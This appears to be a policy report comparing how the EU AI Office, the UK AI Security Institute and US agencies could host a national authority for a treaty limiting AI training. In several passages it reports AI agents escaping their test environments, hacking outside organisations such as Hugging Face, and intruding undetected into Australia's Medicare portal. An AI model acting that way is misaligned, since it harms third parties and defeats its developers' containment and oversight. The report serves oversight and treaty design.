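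Missing laws are even harder to blame on the host ministry. The OPCW's guide lists seven basic measures that even a state with no declarable plants needs, including penalties and controls on chemicals, and most of them normally require legislation. India's parliament passed its act in August 2000, but the government did not bring most of it into force until July 2005, more than eight years after the convention took effect, so parliament can't be blamed for the last five years. The act doesn't explain the wait, and if the authority was already at the centre of government, its position there did not prevent the delay. In the United States, Congress caused most of the delay before the foreign ministry had its powers.

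There is slightly better evidence that a host can affect the office's equipment and staff. Australia's treaty office depended on its ministry's IT division for a database that was still unfinished after three years. In France, a reform of nuclear safety moved the chemical experts to another ministry. These cases show that an office without its own budget and posts can lose control of its equipment and staff for reasons unrelated to the treaty, though neither shows that declarations suffered.

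### A committee for an AI treaty

A committee would let a government prepare for an AI treaty before its ministries had agreed which of them should lead. The foreign, industry, defence and interior ministries could all claim the job, and each would know something the others didn't. Without a committee, a dispute over the host might delay the implementing law. But the government still has to choose a lead ministry when it decides where to house the office, because companies and inspectors will deal with the office far more than with the committee.

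The delays would come mainly from passing files between ministries. Suppose the inspectorate asked France whether a jump in a data centre's electricity use meant an undeclared training run. Under the chemical rules, the question would go to the foreign ministry, then the industry ministry, then probably the experts in the armed forces ministry. The answer would come back the same way. If each office took a day each time it had the file, France would reply after five days. A site with 10,000 H100 chips could perform about 4.3 × 10²⁴ operations in that time, more than four times the limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues.

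Sending the question to all three offices at once would save most of that time. The law could make the responsible minister's answer final after, say, 12 hours unless the prime minister intervened. Other ministries could still object at the committee's next meeting, but they couldn't delay the reply by staying silent.

The foreign minister should also be able to send a declaration back to the ministry that prepared it, a power the French code does not mention. Otherwise, if another government found a mistake, the foreign minister could blame the industry ministry, and the industry ministry could blame experts who worked for someone else. The power would be of little use unless the foreign ministry had at least one or two engineers to read the figures.

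## European Union: an AI regulator as treaty authority

The ministries that carry out the chemical treaty would all have to learn about AI. The European Commission, the EU's executive, already has an AI Office that supervises the companies training the most advanced models. The office enforces part of the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, and about 40 of its 140 staff work on AI safety, according to Agence Europe. Its powers over developers make it a natural host for a treaty authority, but they also give companies a reason to be careful about what they show it.

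### Powers over developers

The AI Act sets rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of tasks and underlie products such as chatbots. Developers must document how they built each model. If a model poses "systemic risks", its developer must also assess and reduce them. These risks include chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control, according to Fortune (2026). The act presumes that a model poses such risks if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations.

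Only the Commission can enforce the rules on models, and its powers took effect on 2 August 2026. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The first four powers in the table apply to models, and the last applies to certain products built on them.

| Power | What it allows | Public use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Request information | Demanding technical documents and anything else needed to check compliance | Requests in August, more by late November |
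| Evaluate a model | Testing by officials or outside experts, with access to source code | None announced |
| Order measures | Making a developer reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | None announced |
| Fine | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None announced |
| Inspect premises in the Union | Entering buildings, copying records, questioning staff, sealing rooms | None announced |

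Article 101 of the act sets the limit on fines, which also applies to a developer that fails to comply with a request for information.

Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), officials evaluating a model can ask for access to its source code, its weights (the numbers that training produces), and the servers that host it. They can get the same access as the developer's own staff, and can make the developer switch off any logging that would record what they look at. But the act's text, in the European Commission's *Article 92*, allows an evaluation only when documents are not enough to judge compliance or when the AI Office is investigating a systemic risk. A treaty law would have to add a power to carry out routine inspections without such grounds.

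The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the act in July, postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems until December 2027 or August 2028 but kept the August 2026 start for the powers over models. It also made the AI Office the sole supervisor of most products that a developer builds on its own model, and gave officials a new power to inspect the premises of the companies responsible. If a company resists, national authorities must help the officials, with the police if necessary. Some countries require a judge's approval, but the judge can't review whether the inspection is necessary or demand the AI Office's case file.

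The AI Office can also charge a company up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day that it refuses an inspection. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion a year, that is about €1.4 million a day, more than 50 times the American penalty for obstructing a chemical inspection. But the inspection power covers AI products rather than the training of models. It is also limited to the company's own premises, and a developer that rents computing power trains its models elsewhere.

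### The first four months

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, wanted to know how developers stop people or AI from stealing their models and how much access they give outside evaluators, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. If a company ignores a request, the Commission can send another, and the company then risks a fine.

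Shortly after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic hacked outside organisations, a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told journalists on 11 September that the Commission could recall models "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By late November, the Commission had asked both companies how many incidents had occurred and how they had changed their security since (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

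*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the incidents also raised the question of whether the AI Act covers a model that escapes while its developer is testing it. The act applies to developers that place models on the Union's market, and it exempts research, testing and development before that point. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) sets out four legal arguments for covering models that a company uses only internally, and objections based on the exemptions.

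This uncertainty would be a serious problem for a treaty that limits training. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a training run above 10²⁴ operations is illegal even if the developer never sells the model. If the AI Office had only its present powers, a developer could argue that the Office had no right to ask about an unreleased model. A treaty law would therefore need to give the Office separate powers over training and over the owners of data centres.

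### Files, procedures and staff

The AI Office would begin with detailed knowledge of the leading developers, which no foreign ministry has. It also has staff whose job is to read technical documentation. But its files do not match what a treaty authority would declare. The act's strictest duties apply above 10²⁵ operations, ten times the level at which the draft's ban would start. The Commission's guidance uses 10²³ operations as a rough minimum for a general-purpose model. A training run of 5 × 10²² operations would need approval under the draft but would probably not appear in the AI Office's files.

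The notification deadline can also come too late. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching 10²⁵ operations or learning that it will reach them. A data centre with 10,000 H100 chips can perform that many in about 12 days, so a developer that learned on the first day that its run would reach the threshold could finish the run before the notification was due.

Many of the AI Office's files concern American companies that do most of their training outside the Union. The American authority would have to declare those training runs. A European authority would declare computing sites in Europe, including some whose owners have never released a model and so have no reason to deal with the AI Office.

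The AI Office's published procedures would be easier to reuse. A developer can object to an outside expert who lacks independence, and the Commission must consider the expert's contracts with any developer over at least the previous 12 months. The AI Office also has a whistleblower tool, which could help a treaty authority find undeclared chips. Companies that build products on someone else's model can report breaches through the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026).

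Other procedures are too slow because a developer has at least 21 days to respond to preliminary findings before the Commission can fine it. In an emergency, the Commission can block a model from the market on initial evidence of a breach, but this would not stop a company from training the model. A law implementing the treaty would need to provide for a separate emergency order that applied to the computing site.

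The AI Office would also need more people. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) cites the think tank Pour Demain, which recommends that the Union have at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose models by 2030. That figure does not include escorts for treaty inspectors. In November, Pour Demain and other groups urged the Union to build the capacity to check developers' statements, such as those about computing use. A treaty authority would need that capacity every day, and the AI Office evidently doesn't have enough of it yet.

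### Armed forces and foreign governments

The AI Act does not apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. If a defence ministry trained a large model in its own data centre, the AI Office would have no record of the model and no right to visit the site. The AI Office also has a limited role in the rest of government. National authorities supervise most AI used by the police and border agencies, and one of them must assist when the AI Office wants access to a public body's data.

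Parliament and the member states could amend the act, but governments would probably resist. The Union's founding treaties make national security the sole responsibility of each member state. A government that already hesitates to show its defence computers to international inspectors would have little reason to show them to the Commission as well.

The AI Office is also a poor choice to speak for Europe in a dispute, because its officials can't commit the 27 member governments, though they can explain a technical discrepancy. The Commission as a whole has more authority, and Uuk notes that Virkkunen is already pursuing global AI rules through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations.

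The talks on the Council of Europe's AI convention show the strength and the limits of that authority. According to *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025), the Commission and the United States dominated the negotiations. But Commission officials deliberately slowed the talks until the member states gave them a mandate in November 2022, and serious negotiations started only the following spring. The delay did little harm in a negotiation, but a similar one would be much worse if another country had just accused a member state of hiding a computing site. The convention also exempts national security, so the Commission did not have to answer for the member states' armed forces.

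### Whether treaty inspections could lead to fines

If the AI Office hosted the treaty authority, its officials would escort inspectors around data centres. During a visit to count chips, an official might notice that a developer's security was weaker than it had told the Commission. The official's colleagues could then open a case that ended in a fine of 3% of the company's worldwide turnover. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, that would be more than €9 billion, by Christoph's estimate. A developer that feared this would show its escorts as little as possible. American law on chemical inspections keeps environmental and safety regulators out of the escort team, but the Union could not do the same if its AI regulator were the host.

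The EU could instead use an information barrier, which stops one part of an organisation from using what another part learns. The treaty staff would work in a separate unit with their own manager and files, which enforcement staff could not access. The law would also ban the Commission from using treaty information as evidence for a fine. This ban would have to cover the Commission's other cases too, because the Commission also enforces competition law against some of the same companies.

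Union law already contains something similar. The July amendments include a recital, an explanatory passage with no binding force of its own, on the Digital Services Act, the Union's law on online platforms. Under it, the Commission can use information from a case under one of the two acts in a case under the other only if the company agrees. Lawmakers have therefore accepted that one part of the Commission may have to disregard information that another part holds.

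Existing rules would also restrict what the AI Office could share under a treaty. The amendments allow it to use information collected under its new supervisory powers only for the purposes of the AI Act, so it could not copy that information into a treaty declaration. The act's confidentiality rule, *Article 78* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), lets the Commission share confidential information with regulators in other countries under suitable arrangements, but it does not mention an international inspectorate. A treaty law would have to allow information to pass from the AI Act's files to the treaty unit and on to the inspectorate, while blocking most information from passing in the other direction.

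A bar on evidence from treaty inspections would be easy to get around. An escort could informally tell a colleague that a certain document was worth reading, and the colleague could then request it under the AI Act. The company would have no way to prove where the idea came from. Under American criminal law, prosecutors who force someone to testify under immunity must later show that their evidence against that person came from an independent source. The Union could put the same burden on the Commission whenever it proposed to fine a company that had recently received treaty inspectors.

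That would deal with most of the worry about fines, but the barrier could not be absolute, because the Commission would have to act if an escort discovered that a dangerous model was about to escape. The law could allow corrective orders in such cases while still ruling out a fine. Companies that took part would then risk having to fix a serious problem, which is reasonable.

It would be harder to convince companies that officials were obeying the rules, because companies can't see inside the AI Office. The same director would manage both units, and staff would move between them during their careers. An agency under a different commissioner would be more credible. But the stricter the separation, the less the treaty authority would gain from the regulator's files and experience, which were the reasons for choosing the regulator as host.

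### The Commission, the member states or both

Under the chemical treaty, each EU member state has its own national authority. This works because the member states are parties to the treaty and have their own powers over chemical plants. For AI, however, they have given the Commission sole responsibility for enforcing the rules on general-purpose models. If an AI treaty also required 27 national authorities, each would have to collect information about models it does not regulate.

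The Commission could not do the whole job either. It has no police, and its inspectors depend on national courts and officials when a company refuses entry. Inspectors from abroad would also need visas and permission to bring in their equipment. Member states grant both, and they also control every military site.

Nuclear safeguards are a working example of a shared arrangement. In 1957, six countries signed the treaty that founded the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom). Under its rules, operators of civilian nuclear plants send accounts of their nuclear material to the Commission, which checks the accounts, inspects the plants and reports to the IAEA. Under a 1973 agreement, the IAEA's inspectors often work alongside the Commission's but draw their own conclusions.

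Euratom lets the Commission withdraw a company's nuclear material or, together with the member state, put the company under outside administration for up to four months. In 1990 it imposed outside administration on Advanced Nuclear Fuels, a German manufacturer that had exported uranium by mistake. A similar power to appoint a temporary manager could be useful at a data centre whose owner had ignored an order to stop a training run.

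Member states still do some of the work themselves. Under the Additional Protocol, the Commission reports mainly on nuclear material, while the states report on matters such as research that uses no nuclear material and the manufacture of sensitive equipment, though some have asked the Commission to do this for them. Finland also runs a national control system alongside Euratom's. The Commission does not check material for defence, and France, which has nuclear weapons, has a separate agreement with the IAEA.

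The same division would suit an AI treaty fairly well. The Commission could compile declarations for civilian computing sites and training runs, while each state declared its military sites, provided police and visas, and answered challenge inspections through its foreign ministry. An annex to the treaty should list who reports what, as the Additional Protocol does. The annex would also need a rule for mixed sites, as France has for chemical plants. Without one, the Commission and the state could each assume that the other had declared them.

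Euratom also shows how sharing the work causes delays. The Union's members signed the Additional Protocol in September 1998, but it took effect only in April 2004, after all of them had ratified it. An AI treaty's thresholds might have to fall every year, so five and a half years would be too long for each revision. The member states would have to let the Commission accept technical changes on their behalf.

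Other countries may also doubt whether Europeans will check one another strictly. The Soviet Union objected to Euratom in the 1960s, arguing that its members would be inspecting themselves. The solution was to give the IAEA the right to reach independent conclusions, and an AI inspectorate would need the same right.

### National AI regulators

The AI Act requires each member state to name regulators for the AI systems that the AI Office does not supervise, and to make one of them a single point of contact. Greece's copyright organisation, OPI, points out that enforcement depends on governments naming these bodies and giving them enough resources. Many governments were late, and the July amendments give the delay in setting up national authorities as one reason for postponing the rules on high-risk systems.

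Governments have made different choices. Spain created a specialised agency, AESIA, in 2023 and attached it to the ministry for digital transformation. Italy gave part of the work to its cybersecurity agency. Ireland had named 15 existing bodies by September 2025, including the central bank, the data protection commission and the regulator for medicines and medical devices. It planned to add a central AI office under its enterprise ministry to coordinate them.

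An agency like AESIA could host the member state's share of a treaty authority. Its staff understand AI products, and under the amended act they can already carry out inspections for the AI Office. But they do not supervise the most advanced models, and would need training before they could judge a declaration about computing use. They would also need a faster way to work with the AI Office. If a national regulator suspects a breach by a company that the AI Office supervises, the Office can take up to four months to tell the regulator whether it will act. A large data centre could finish a banned run in little more than a day.

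A country that leaves AI to several sector regulators has a more basic problem, because none of them has authority over a company that trains a general model in a rented data centre, or the power to enter the building. A central bank can ask how a lender uses AI to approve loans, and a medical regulator can examine software that reads scans, but training a general model does not belong to any sector.

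The single point of contact is of limited help, because an office can forward questions without having the power to get them answered. A country outside the Union may not have a point of contact at all. In Britain, for example, a single AI regulator is still only a proposal. Such a country would have to create one office with powers over large computing sites, whatever their owners use them for. Sector regulators could still help by telling that office when a bank or hospital group buys an unusual number of chips.

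## United Kingdom: the AI Security Institute and the case for a separate regulator

Britain has no regulator for advanced AI, but its AI Security Institute is the strongest technical safety institute. It tests the most capable models before companies release them. It has more than 100 technical specialists, while about 40 people work on AI safety in the EU's AI Office. But the institute can't demand a model, enter a data centre or fine a company. In autumn 2026, parliamentary committees pressed the government for legal controls on AI, raising the question of whether the institute or a new regulator should enforce them.

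### What the institute does

The government founded the institute in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and changed "Safety" to "Security" in February 2025. Kyle (2025), then science secretary, told a Commons committee that the new name reflected the institute's focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Lloyd of Effra explained in *AI Security Institute* (2025) that the institute's researchers also study the risks of systems that act autonomously. They test the safeguards that developers build into their models.

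The institute has expertise that most governments lack. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release, and with attracting leading engineers even though private companies pay more. Independent evaluators and several other national institutes use Inspect, its open-source software for running tests. Under a treaty, two governments that disagreed about a model could use Inspect to run the same test and compare results.

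Testing a model is different from checking a declaration, though. The institute's staff test what a finished model can do, such as whether it can break into a computer network. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, a national authority would mainly need to know how many chips a site has and how many operations a training run used. People who understand how companies train models could learn this work quickly, but they would need chip inventories, electricity bills and training logs, which a developer can withhold when it submits a model for testing.

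Developers give the institute access to their models voluntarily. In June, a minister told the House of Lords that the institute was one of "only a handful of organisations" with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In return, developers get free testing from people who also work with Britain's national security community, according to Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*. Those contacts probably help the institute test whether a model could assist with a weapon, because a company's own staff may not know which details are dangerous.

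### Which minister answers for it

The institute's parent department is hard to identify because the government reorganised its ministries in 2026. On 30 November, when the institute published de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), its website still placed it in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. But science and innovation now appear in the name of another ministry, the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. According to *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter from a House of Commons committee chair, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, works in both that department and the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister.

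The business department is the institute's most likely parent department, because it seems to have taken over science. The other main candidate is the Cabinet Office, which announced the institute's latest tests in October. The choice would matter for a treaty, because the business department would share METI's conflict of interest, while the Cabinet Office would expose the institute to pressure from the prime minister.

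The institute also has no statutory basis, so ministers can move it or change its priorities without Parliament's approval. If they moved it, it would bring no statutory powers with it, unlike Britain's chemical weapons authority.

Parliament has had some trouble reaching the institute. On 7 September the Business and Trade Committee (2026) wrote to the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, that a request for a meeting in July had not been confirmed until that week. The institute did give evidence on 13 October, after former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic and representatives of four AI companies, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). An office that answers for a treaty would have to reply to MPs promptly, even if a research body perhaps need not.

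### Ten gaps in Britain's rules

Five weeks later, the same Commons committee (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade) published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which lists ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety. The right-hand column of the table assesses what the institute could do to help close each gap, and is not part of the committee's findings.

| Gap | What the institute could contribute |
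|---|---|
| No definitions of acceptable harms and risk thresholds | Evidence for the ministers who set the limits |
| No statutory powers for access to models | Testing, once someone else has ordered access |
| No independent verification of safety claims | Checks, but only with the company's consent at present |
| Weak controls on internal use, training and containment | Advice on how to contain a model |
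| No proof of safety before release | An opinion on whether a developer's evidence is good enough |
| No mandatory incident reporting | Analysis of the reports |
| No power to restrict or halt deployment | Test results to support an order |
| Weak safeguards for irreversible release | Tests before a developer publishes a model for anyone to download |
| Inadequate liability and redress | Expert evidence in court |
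| Weak protection for whistleblowers | Help in judging technical allegations |

The committee calls the institute's work "invaluable" but does not think voluntary cooperation is enough. Cooperation doesn't guarantee that the institute will see a new model before release, that a company will disclose an incident, or that anyone will act when the institute and a company disagree about safety. If the institute's tests suggested that a model could help someone make a nerve agent, and the developer's own tests suggested that it couldn't, the developer would decide whether to release it under the present arrangements.

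Independent verification would cover claims that a test of the model can't settle, such as a developer's claim that its systems can't escape their test environment. In July 2026 several OpenAI agents escaped theirs and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts models and datasets. An outside engineer might have found the weakness beforehand, but only with access to the company's test systems as well as its model. In September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient after the incident.

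In its summary, the committee describes the missing power as one to restrict or halt deployment. A treaty that limited training would need more. Powers over internal use, training and containment, which are also missing, are closer to what a treaty requires. If Parliament gave a regulator power over releases only, Britain might be able to keep a dangerous model off the market but still be unable to stop its developer from training it.

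The committee's reasoning favours a regulator separate from the institute. The committee says Britain must protect and strengthen the institute's access to talent and the voluntary cooperation it has relied on. An institute that could punish companies might lose some of that cooperation. The committee also wants the government, which is accountable to Parliament, to decide which risks society should accept, with research institutions informing those decisions. The institute would then supply the evidence, and a minister or a regulator with a mandate from Parliament would decide how to act on it.

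In September, another committee had asked for a new body. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) deals mainly with matters such as discrimination, privacy and the right to a remedy. The committee wanted an oversight body "with teeth" that covered the entire AI supply chain, as Woollacott reported in *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (2026). That remit is much wider than a treaty's. A regulator that spent most of its time on biased recruitment software might not keep enough engineers to check a training run, so it would need a separate unit for the largest models and computing sites.

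New laws would not give Britain control over most leading developers because, as *Guardrails for growth* acknowledges, American and Chinese firms make the majority of the most advanced models, outside Britain's legal reach. The committee therefore also wants an international convention, and has asked for evidence on how Britain could help secure one in 2027. A treaty would reduce this problem, because the British authority would mainly need power over data centres in Britain.

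### The government's position

In 2025 ministers saw little need for new powers. When asked whether the institute would get a statutory basis, Clark replied in *AI Security Institute* (2025) that most AI systems "should be regulated at the point of use" by existing expert regulators. That approach does not cover the training of general models, which belongs to no sector.

By October 2026 the government had become more willing to legislate. On 12 October, Narayan told Parliament in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) that Britain could not rely solely on developers to assess and manage the risks of their own products. He announced work on a plan for responding when AI agents cause serious harm, and said the government would explore how British hardware expertise could help verify claims about AI. He also extended a programme that uses AI to find weaknesses in government software, after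 two pilots had dealt with 1,352 weaknesses in 18 departments. According to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), the government would also look at how organisations could report near misses as well as incidents.

In a speech the same day, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), the minister recalled the factory inspectorate of 1833. Earlier laws to protect children in mills had achieved little because the state could not enforce them. The inspectorate began with four inspectors for thousands of mills. Britain has the opposite problem with AI, since it has more than 100 specialists and no law for them to enforce. Narayan promised to legislate "wherever necessary", but his measures did not give the institute a legal right to see models before release.

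A week later, on 19 October, the government tabled an AI clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which sets security rules for essential services. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the clause as a way to understand how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent a repeat, with the details to follow in secondary legislation after consultation with industry. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads the clause much more broadly, as letting the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their products, require them to run tests and penalise those that refuse. She also objected that the government had introduced it so late that Parliament would have perhaps one day to examine it.

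Even on Smith's reading, the clause would reach AI companies through their customers. If an energy company or data centre used a model, the government could treat the model's developer as a critical supplier. A model that a developer kept for its own staff would probably fall outside the clause unless an essential service depended on it. The clause could therefore help with incidents and with models in wide use, but it would be a poor basis for enforcing a limit on training.

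The bill had not become law by 30 November, when the government was still promising to pass it and planning another amendment, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). The bill would bring data centres under the cyber rules and require companies to report serious attacks within 24 hours. An AI authority could build on these rules, because officials would already know many of the sites it had to declare.

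The government's plans for sharing information could also conflict with a treaty. According to Telecompaper, the government intends to limit international sharing of information under the bill to the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). An inspectorate with staff from China, India or Brazil would not qualify. The law implementing a treaty would need an exception for declarations, or the bill might forbid British officials to share information that the treaty required them to send.

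Some in industry had doubts about the reporting rules. Carla Baker of the security company Palo Alto Networks said that their effect would depend on which organisations they covered and how they defined an incident, as Muncaster reported in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (2026). She added that companies must monitor their agents while they are running, and cited an OpenAI agent's intrusion into Australia's Medicare portal, which took months to detect and disclose. A 24-hour reporting deadline does not help while an incident goes undetected, which could be for three months.

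In a letter dated 29 November, the institute's two directors warned the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that AI improving itself without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months", according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). They were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. They also found no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

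Burnham asked the institute to publish the letter and announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. He also called for an international agreement under which independent experts could check how developers manage risks. But at home he only asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with evaluation. The government had accepted the committee's point about independent checks as a goal for the world's largest economies, but had not yet said how it would enforce them in Britain.

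### Whether the testers should also compel

Giving the institute legal powers would be the quickest way to close the gap in its reach. Its staff know the models, and with those powers they could order access, run the tests and act on the results without persuading another office. A new regulator would also need engineers and would compete for them with the institute and with better-paying companies, which might leave both the regulator and the institute understaffed.

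The institute's tests are also of limited use if companies can ignore the results. The Labour MP Dodds, in *Artificial Intelligence*, pointed out that its pre-release analysis of models had not prevented Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, from producing more than 3 million sexualised images. In September peers called for emergency powers to shut down dangerous systems, according to Kelly's *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security* (2026).

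The case against giving the institute enforcement powers is that companies may show a friendly tester more than they would show an official who could punish them. A law can require a developer to hand over a model and certain documents, but it is much harder to require an engineer to mention that something odd happened in training last week. If the institute could impose fines, the developer's lawyers would probably want to approve such conversations beforehand. Some of its researchers might also leave if their job changed from studying models to building legal cases.

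Nobody has given the institute such powers, so there is no direct evidence that it would lose this kind of access. Australia's treaty office can prosecute chemical companies and still helps them prepare for inspections and protect their secrets. But those companies need its permits and usually have less valuable secrets than an AI developer. The fear of losing access is reasonable, especially for conversations that no law would require, but those who hold it can't say how much access Britain would lose.

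### Access granted, delayed and refused

The evidence about voluntary access is stronger, but mixed. At a summit in November 2023, leading developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. Within months some had failed to do so. Rowe reports in *MPs on AI* that in 2024 a Commons committee found that the institute had been unable to get access to some developers' models, and asked the next government to identify any developers that had refused. A statutory power to require access would have been useful then, because the companies themselves were the obstacle.

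Cooperation later improved, as the early access to Mythos and Fable showed. But in the June House of Lords debate, a peer said that President Donald Trump had given Anthropic less than 90 minutes to block access to both models for anyone who was not an American citizen. Britain could lose access under such an order even if Anthropic was willing to cooperate.

The institute faced a similar problem in September. The White House asked leading developers to withhold new models from it until American agencies had finished their own reviews, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri recount. British ministers and officials then negotiated with the companies and the American government, including at the United Nations General Assembly in New York. The institute regained access after 17 days, and by 12 October it was testing new models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

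A delay of that length might do little harm to a test if the developer also postponed the release. It would be far too long for treaty work, because a large data centre could finish a banned training run in little more than a day.

A British statute would not have solved the September problem. American companies would have had to choose between a British order and a request from the White House, and some would probably have kept their new models out of Britain until the dispute ended. A treaty could do more, because the United States would have promised to allow the tests.

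Heavier regulation might also mean that Britain gets new models later. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States. The EU's AI Act may explain part of its higher rate, but so may its privacy and competition laws. These figures are a reason to write the law carefully, but only a weak argument against having one.

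The EU's experience also shows that legal powers do not produce tests by themselves. In its first four months with the power to order evaluations of models, the Commission announced none. The institute had already been testing models for years without any legal powers. Four months is too short to call the Commission's approach a failure, but Britain would be unwise to give up its voluntary tests for a power it might seldom use.

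The best solution is to keep the institute as the tester and give a separate regulator the power to compel access. The institute would keep working with companies that cooperate. If a developer refused a test, the institute would report the refusal, and the regulator could order access and ask the institute to run the test. Japan's METI uses its technical institute in much the same way for chemical inspections. Companies would know that refusing had consequences, but that the engineers they talked to could not fine them.

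The law would have to specify what happens when a voluntary test reveals a serious danger, because the institute could hardly keep that from the regulator. It could require the institute to report specified dangers, such as a model that gives real help with a biological weapon, and keep everything else confidential. A developer might still hold some things back, but it would know before opening its systems which findings the institute had to report and the regulator could use as evidence.

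A separate regulator would not end the shortage of engineers. The government could lend the institute's specialists to the regulator for a year or two, which would be cheaper than building two complete teams. The latest Budget put another £500 million into AI, but this has to cover cyber defence and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils as well as testing.

### Treaty tasks for the institute

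Some treaty work could start before Parliament passes any law. The institute could test models for the British government and help decide which private evaluators are good enough to do the same. Burnham has already asked it to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, and has offered the institute's expertise to other countries. It could also train staff at the similar bodies that ten other countries have set up, often with British help.

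Its engineers could also advise diplomats on other states' declarations. If a government declared an unusually small training run for a very capable model, the engineers could judge whether better methods might explain the figure or whether it looked false. They should also practise checking computing use at a British data centre whose owner volunteers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the institute to study verification with the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds ambitious research.

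That partnership would need strict rules on conflicts of interest. In her September letter, Onwurah objected that ARIA's chair, Matt Clifford, intended to stay in the post after taking a global lobbying role at Anthropic. She asked what would prevent the sharing of commercially valuable information, even by accident. Other developers would ask the same question before letting a joint research team examine their data centres.

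The UK would need a statute to make unwilling data centre owners register their chips, keep training logs and admit inspectors, and to make developers report incidents. The regulator should hold the power to enforce these duties, but the act could let it send the institute's staff to a site as technical advisers. The staff would need a legal duty to protect what they saw and permission to pass relevant findings to the inspectorate. Because the institute works closely with the security services, the act should also bar the use of treaty visits to collect other information. Otherwise, foreign companies would have good reason to object to the institute's engineers.

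The institute should publish its assessment, and an elected minister should decide whether to act on it and defend that decision to other governments. The institute should not issue fines, order a company to stop a training run or speak for Britain in a dispute. It also should not decide when the whole world must pause, as such institutes would under the "conditional" treaty described by the Existential Risk Observatory. In the November letter, the institute's directors could properly tell the prime minister that they were worried and highly uncertain, because their job was to describe the evidence. If their finding triggered a pause automatically, companies and foreign governments would press them to sound more certain or less worried than they were.

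## United States, 2026: AI testing under White House and intelligence leadership

The United States also has a government centre that tests advanced AI models with their developers' consent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which belongs to the Commerce Department. The centre receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. In 2026 the White House and the security agencies gained influence over this kind of testing, largely by reducing the centre's role. None of the changes concerned a treaty, but they give some idea of how a security agency would administer one.

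### From the June order to the November report

The Commerce Department set up the centre as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, on President Joe Biden's instructions. The Trump administration renamed it in June 2025, according to *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained at the time that earlier officials had used national security as a pretext for "censorship and regulations". A year later, the administration itself cited national security as the reason for a larger government role.

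Some of what followed is on paper, and some rests on anonymous sources.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 2 June | Executive Order 14409 gives a security agency the main decision about testing | Published order |
| 9 June | Officials tell the centre to pause its public reports | Newspaper report citing unnamed sources |
| 3 August | The White House finishes a voluntary testing framework | White House statement, but no published text |
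| 4 October | President Donald Trump puts the intelligence director in charge of an AI task force | Trump's own announcement |
| 8 November | Centre officials have a new, informal line to the White House | Two unnamed former officials |

The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, Homeland Security and the Defense Department (which the administration calls the Department of War) 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects secret government networks, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The departments must consult the Commerce Department through NIST's director. The order mentions neither the testing centre nor the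 State Department.

The same three departments also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. This section of the order expressly does not authorise a compulsory licence for new models.

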